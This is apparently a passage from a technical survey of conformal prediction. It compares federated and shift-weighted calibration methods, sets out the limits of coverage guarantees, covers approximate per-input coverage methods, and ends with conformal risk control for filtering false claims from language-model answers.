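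Local calibration used only 50 images in this comparison, not the 500 fitting images. If those 500 have true labels, a client could calibrate on all 550 itself, which would reduce the standard deviation of its coverage from 4.2 points to about 1.3. The 2024 method could do no better in this experiment even with perfect weights, and it also needs other clients and an assumption about the shift. Using other clients' data is much easier to justify if the fitting images are unlabelled. The mixture could then be fitted with the classifier's predicted labels, and the paper's wording allows this, since it refers to data "classified" as a given label.

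### Rival methods

*One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only one round of communication. Each client sends the server one quantile of its scores, and the server takes a quantile of those quantiles. The method works for any data distribution, as long as all clients have the same one.

A method by Lu and colleagues, also from 2023, allows clients to differ but guarantees coverage only for new cases from a mixture of all clients' distributions. Plassier and colleagues put its average error at the order of n/N for n clients, which is worse than 1/√N once n exceeds √N. More seriously, a client with unusual data can still have poor coverage, like the client with 63.4% coverage in the invented example. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) extends the approach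 to guarantee coverage for groups, which may be specific to one client or span several.

Vejling and colleagues combine weighting with the quantile-of-quantiles idea. Each client weights its scores by the ratio of the target's input distribution to its own and computes a quantile. The server takes a weighted quantile of these quantiles, giving more influence to clients with larger effective sample sizes. Their method requires every client's data to cover everything the target might encounter, whereas the 2024 method requires this only of the pooled data.

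They compared the methods on nine datasets, with 11 clients that each had 100 calibration points. The table shows results for two of the datasets, one for predicting concrete strength and the other CIFAR-10-C with altered brightness, under the strongest shift they tested. The target coverage was again 90%. "Typical miss" is the average distance, in percentage points, between 90% and the coverage with a given calibration set.

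| Method | Concrete: coverage | Concrete: typical miss | CIFAR-10-C: coverage | CIFAR-10-C: typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data only | 89.65% | 2.71 | 89.16% | 2.67 |
| Unweighted pool | 84.26% | 5.74 | 89.06% | 2.40 |
| Humbert and colleagues | 84.17% | 5.83 | 89.40% | 2.54 |
| 2024 method, as adapted | 89.93% | 1.58 | 85.23% | 6.52 |
| Vejling and colleagues | 90.78% | 1.85 | 90.32% | 2.89 |

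On the concrete data, weighting corrected a serious shortfall in coverage, and the 2024 method had the smallest typical coverage error. On CIFAR-10-C, the pooled data already gave close to 90% coverage without weighting, and weighting made it worse, presumably because the estimated weights were poor. The 2024 method's typical coverage error was smaller than the newer method's on four of the nine datasets and larger on the other five.

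However, the version that Vejling and colleagues tested differs from the original. They estimated the weights with a neural network instead of Gaussian mixtures, and they left the target client out of the denominator. This omission removes the upper limit on the weights and causes the target's own data to be weighted incorrectly. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the 2024 method, particularly where the tested version did badly.

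Vejling and colleagues also list the 2024 method as having no calibration-conditional guarantee, although Theorem 2.1 provides one under the 2024 paper's definition of the term. Theorem 2.1 limits how far coverage strays from 90%, but coverage can still be below 90% for many calibration sets, perhaps about half. Vejling and colleagues want coverage of at least 90% for a chosen share of calibration sets, which requires a higher threshold.

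In principle, Theorem 2.1 can also guarantee an error rate of at most α if the user runs the method with α − τ in place of α. But τ must then be below α, which would require more than 70,000 calibration points in the synthetic example with α = 0.1.

Vejling and colleagues instead approximate the spread of coverage with a Beta distribution based on the effective sample size, and raise the threshold accordingly. Their proof assumes exact weights and holds only in the limit of large samples, so it gives no guarantee for a particular finite pool. In their experiments, the target was at least 90% coverage with 90% of calibration sets. Their method met this target on seven of the nine datasets, and the adapted 2024 method met it on two. On four datasets, the adapted 2024 method reached 90% coverage with fewer than 80% of calibration sets. Smaller shortfalls mean little, since local calibration,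 for which the theory is exact, reached 90% coverage with only 85% to 87% of calibration sets.

Part of that failure comes from the benchmark's design. Vejling and colleagues set the threshold as if the 2024 method's 1,100 weighted points were equivalent to 1,100 equally weighted ones, which understates the spread. The 2024 method could also use the effective sample size. In the synthetic example, it would then need to aim for about 95% coverage to get at least 90% with nine calibration sets out of ten.

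## What does a coverage guarantee certify about a model's output?

A coverage guarantee certifies that a procedure's prediction sets contain the truth at a given long-run rate, such as 90%. This rate describes the procedure as a whole, not the probability that the set for a particular patient contains the truth.

A computer could achieve exactly 90% coverage without any model by returning every possible label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. The chance that a particular set contained the true label would then be either 100% or zero, depending on whether the set was full or empty. Neither kind of set would help a doctor, since coverage places no limit on the size of a set.

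Ordinary methods have a milder version of this problem. Suppose 600 of 1,000 prediction sets contain a single label, and all 100 misses are among those 600. Overall coverage is 90%, but a hospital that acted automatically on the single-label sets would be wrong about 17% of the time.

Average coverage can also hide low coverage in one group. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 850 of 900 adults and 50 of 100 children, coverage is 90% overall and 50% for children.

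Gaps on real data can be larger. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calibrated an image classifier on clip art of 65 kinds of object and tested it on photographs. Overall coverage was 98.1%, above the 90% target, but coverage for the worst class was 19.2%. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the worst-class figure to 86.4% and the average set size from 1.56 labels to 3.31. Separate thresholds did almost nothing when they moved an action-recognition model to recordings from a different sensor, where overall coverage was about 50% and coverage for the worst class was close to zero.

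### Is the assumed shift the real one?

Even the average coverage rate depends on conditions that someone has to check, starting with the kind of shift. Under label shift, the scores for a given label should follow the same distribution at every client. Clients with labelled data can check this, but small samples make it difficult. In the 2023 CIFAR-10 experiment, the target client would have only two or three calibration examples of most labels.

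A modest violation of the label shift assumption is enough to break the guarantee. In *From matrix inversion to constraints*, Li, Han and Ma simulated five classes and increased the variance of the target's inputs by 20% within each class. Coverage fell to about 87% even with the true label weights. They also calibrated on pictures of road objects from Singapore and tested on ones from Boston, where trailers were 26 times as common. The true label weights again gave less than 90% coverage, so the two cities probably differed in more than label frequency.

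Han and colleagues proved that if the shift is unrestricted, labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data are not enough in general to determine the right threshold for each class, so finding it may require labels from the target.

Suppose 30% of a hospital's scans look unfamiliar, and the model gives pneumonia a high nonconformity score on all of them. In one scenario, none of these patients has pneumonia. In another, all of them do, and they make up half of the hospital's pneumonia cases. The scans are the same in both scenarios, so a method that doesn't use diagnoses must treat them the same way. To cover 90% of pneumonia cases in the second scenario, it must include pneumonia in the prediction sets for at least 80% of the unfamiliar scans. In the first scenario, including pneumonia for those scans is unnecessary and adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 labels to the average set.

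The formal result assumes at least two classes and two separate regions of inputs, each with positive probability at the target. It also assumes that, for some class, every score in one region exceeds, by a fixed margin, the threshold that would suffice in the other. Two target distributions then fit all the available data but need different thresholds for that class. Any rule, even a randomised one, that covers every class under both distributions must return larger sets than necessary under one of them.

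Despite this result, a method can still cover every class by returning all the labels, and it can do better if label shift, covariate shift or some other known relation connects source and target. The result also does not apply directly to the two federated papers, where the target client has some labelled data of its own.

### Are the weights accurate?

Even when label shift holds, the weights must be estimated from data, and Li, Han and Ma show that treating the estimates as exact can leave coverage below the target. With 100 labelled source examples and 100 unlabelled target examples, weighted conformal prediction fell clearly short of 90% coverage over 1,000 repetitions, although the estimated weights were right on average.

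Their remedy starts from how often a classifier makes each error on the source data and how often it predicts each label on the target data. They put a confidence interval around each of these uncertain frequencies and keep every combination of weights that fits all the intervals. For each candidate label, they use the highest threshold that any of these combinations produces. If the set of combinations contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ, coverage is at least 1 − α − δ.

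The table gives results from their five-class simulation. The last two columns are for the case where label shift is false.

| Sample size | Estimated weights | Confidence region | True weights, label shift false | Confidence region, label shift false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.7% | 93.6% | 87.2% | 91.3% |
| 5,000 | 90.1% | 91.9% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| 100,000 | 90.0% | 90.5% | 87.2% | 87.5% |

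With a sample size of 50, using the region made the average set about 14% larger than using the true weights. That is a large increase here, because the plain estimates lost only 0.3 points of coverage. The region is more useful when the shift is extreme. On a news dataset with 24 classes, coverage fell below the target with the plain estimates but not with the region. These results use sampling to approximate the highest threshold. The approximation can be slightly too low, so it lacks the formal guarantee. An exact version based on a box around the region keeps the guarantee but gives somewhat larger sets.

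The last column shows why good coverage is not reliable evidence for label shift. With little data, the region is wide enough to reach 90% coverage despite the error in the assumption, so a pilot study could meet the target even though label shift does not hold. As data accumulate, the region shrinks and coverage drops below 90%.

### Is there enough data, and has the distribution moved?

A calibration set large enough to guarantee an overall coverage rate may be far too small to guarantee a rate for each class. Han and colleagues propose labelling fresh target cases and setting each class's threshold high enough that all classes simultaneously reach 90% coverage, with a chosen confidence. For 60 classes and 95% confidence, every class needs at least 74 labelled examples before its threshold is finite, or 4,440 in total. With 79 per class, the sets in their action-recognition test were 4.4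 times as large as those from ordinary per-class thresholds, and with 149 they were still 2.25 times as large. Rare classes require more labelling, since a hospital that labels cases at random needs about 7,400 to find 74 examples of a class that makes up 1% of cases.

A threshold calibrated on a hospital's past data may no longer give the promised coverage once the hospital has a new scanner or different patients. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that exchangeability is hard to verify, and they bound the loss of coverage using unlabelled new data. The true label's score is unknown for each new case, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores among the candidate labels. The distribution of true scores therefore lies between the distributions of these lowest and highest scores, which limits how far it can be from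 the distribution of calibration scores. Their main bound is for the coverage gap averaged over all possible target levels, and it can be loose when nothing is known about the shift.

Labelling a sample of recent cases is a more direct way to check coverage. If coverage had fallen from 90% to 63.4%, as in the invented example with labels A and B, about 32 of 50 sets would contain the true label instead of 45, a drop that is easy to notice. But a standard one-sided test at the 5% level needs nearly 800 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87.2%.

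### Why not guarantee coverage for every input?

The rule that returns every label nine times out of ten has 90% coverage for each input. Without assumptions about the data, no method with that guarantee can do much better. Vovk proved a version of this in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman proved another in 2014. The obstacle, as Han and colleagues point out, is that any exact input has probability zero when inputs vary continuously.

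A method that guarantees 90% coverage for each individual scan, whatever the population, must include every possible label in its set about 90% of the time. The calibration data will almost certainly contain nothing within a small enough neighbourhood of a given patient's scan. A second population could differ from the first only inside that neighbourhood, where every patient has asthma. Its calibration data would almost certainly look the same, so the method would return the same set. To have 90% coverage there, the set must include asthma with a probability of about 90%, and the same reasoning holds for every other label. The argument does not apply to groups that recur, such as age bands, because each can have its own calibration data.

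In two 2025 papers, Panov's group therefore aimed for approximate per-input coverage while keeping marginal coverage exact. Both methods assume that calibration and test data come from the same distribution, so they do not replace weighting.

*Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues, 2024), published at the ICLR conference, introduces the first method, CP². CP² starts with a model that estimates the distribution of answers for an input. In the most tested version, the model draws a sample of plausible answers, and the prediction set consists of all values within some radius of any of them. A second sample gives the radius that should capture 90% of answers if the model is right. The method divides the distance between each calibration example's true answer and the nearest sampled answer by that example's radius. The threshold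 is a quantile of these ratios, and it multiplies the radius for each new input. If the threshold is 1.2, a radius of 2 becomes 2.4 for an easy input and a radius of 40 becomes 48 for a hard one.

The marginal guarantee of 90% holds even if the model is poor. Coverage for a particular input can fall short of 90% by up to the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event), plus a calibration error. If that distance is 0.2, the theorem allows coverage for that input to fall to 70% or slightly lower. The distance is unknown in practice, so the bound can be used to explain when the method works, but not to certify a particular prediction set.

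One of their tests used data on Facebook comments, with 2,000 calibration points and 50 random splits. They searched for the worst slab, which is the slice of the input space with the lowest coverage among those that hold at least 10% of the data. To avoid exaggerating the problem, they found the slab using a quarter of the data and measured coverage on the rest.

| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in worst slab | Average set size (standard deviations) |
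|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal prediction | 90% | 49% | 0.47 |
| Sampled answers, one radius for all inputs | 90% | 64% | 0.28 |
| Model's own radius, uncalibrated | 93% | 92% | 0.58 |
| CP², two versions | 90% | 88–89% | 0.56–0.59 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 90% | 90% | 0.37 |

CP² removed nearly all of the gap. But conformalized quantile regression, an established method that estimates a lower and an upper limit for each input, did as well here with much smaller sets. CP² had a clearer advantage on weather data, where its worst-slab coverage was 88–89%, against 85% for quantile regression, and its sets were smaller. It also extends naturally to answers made up of several numbers.

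The second method requires less of the model, only an estimate of the 90% quantile of the nonconformity score for each input. Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues describe it in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (ICML 2025). They fit the estimate on one part of the calibration data, then divide each remaining score by its estimated quantile, or subtract the quantile, and run ordinary split conformal prediction on the results. Inputs with typically large errors get larger prediction sets, and marginal coverage remains exact even if the estimates are poor. At a given input, the coverage error is the error in the estimated quantile, measured as a probability, plus terms for the average quantile error and the finite calibration set.

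They tested how much the estimate matters in a simulation where errors grow with the input. They mixed increasing amounts of noise into the true quantile and measured coverage on the worst-covered 10% of inputs over 1,000 runs.

| Share of noise in the quantile estimate | Coverage on worst 10% of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1/3 | 84% |
| 2/3 | 75% |
| 1 | 59% |

Marginal coverage holds in all four rows, so a user who checked only the overall rate could not tell them apart. Without rectification, ordinary conformal prediction would cover roughly two-thirds of cases on the worst 10% of inputs in this simulation. Rectifying with a rough estimate of the quantile is therefore better than not rectifying, while rectifying with pure noise is worse.

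*ReCIRC*, by Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to conformal risk control, a 2024 method that limits an average loss instead of the rate of missed answers. In one experiment, the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that a model missed in a colonoscopy image, with a target of 10%. A single threshold concentrated the missed pixels in difficult images, while the rectified version kept the loss near 10% across difficulty levels.

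### What changes with language models?

A language model's answer can mix true and false claims in one sentence, and no one can list all the acceptable answers to an open question. Panov discusses this problem, but not coverage guarantees, in MBZUAI's *Separating fact from fiction with uncertainty quantification* (2024). He says that readers have "no way to distinguish what is correct from what isn't", and that highlighting where a model is unsure would make these systems much more trustworthy. He expects that any model "will have issues", and he favours tools that work on top of existing models because retraining large networks is expensive. The article also says, without attributing the point to Panov, that models able to abstain are particularly valuable in medicine.

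The method he describes there, claim-conditioned probability, scores the uncertainty of each claim using the probabilities that a language model assigned to its words. These scores rank claims by risk but have no coverage guarantee, so a reader who discards the riskiest fifth still does not know how many of the remaining claims are false.

Conformal risk control could add a guarantee to such scores. Suppose people have checked every claim in 99 answers, and a filter deletes claims whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Count a filtered answer as a failure if any false claim remains. A stricter filter can only reduce the number of failures, which is the property the method needs. For a 10% limit, the rule that Marcondes e Resende and colleagues restate requires

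(99/100) × (failures/99) + 1/100 ≤ 0.10

so the threshold may leave at most 9 failures among the 99 answers. On average over calibration sets and new questions, at most 10% of filtered answers would then contain a false claim.

This guarantee has the same limits as the one for diagnoses. A filter that deletes every claim meets the target, and the failures may be concentrated in one subject, such as medicine. The new questions must also resemble the 99 whose answers people checked. If those were about celebrities and users then ask about case law, claims with the same uncertainty score may have a different chance of being wrong. Weighting by how common each type of question is would not correct this. Updating the language model changes both the claims and their scores, so people would have to check a new set of answers.
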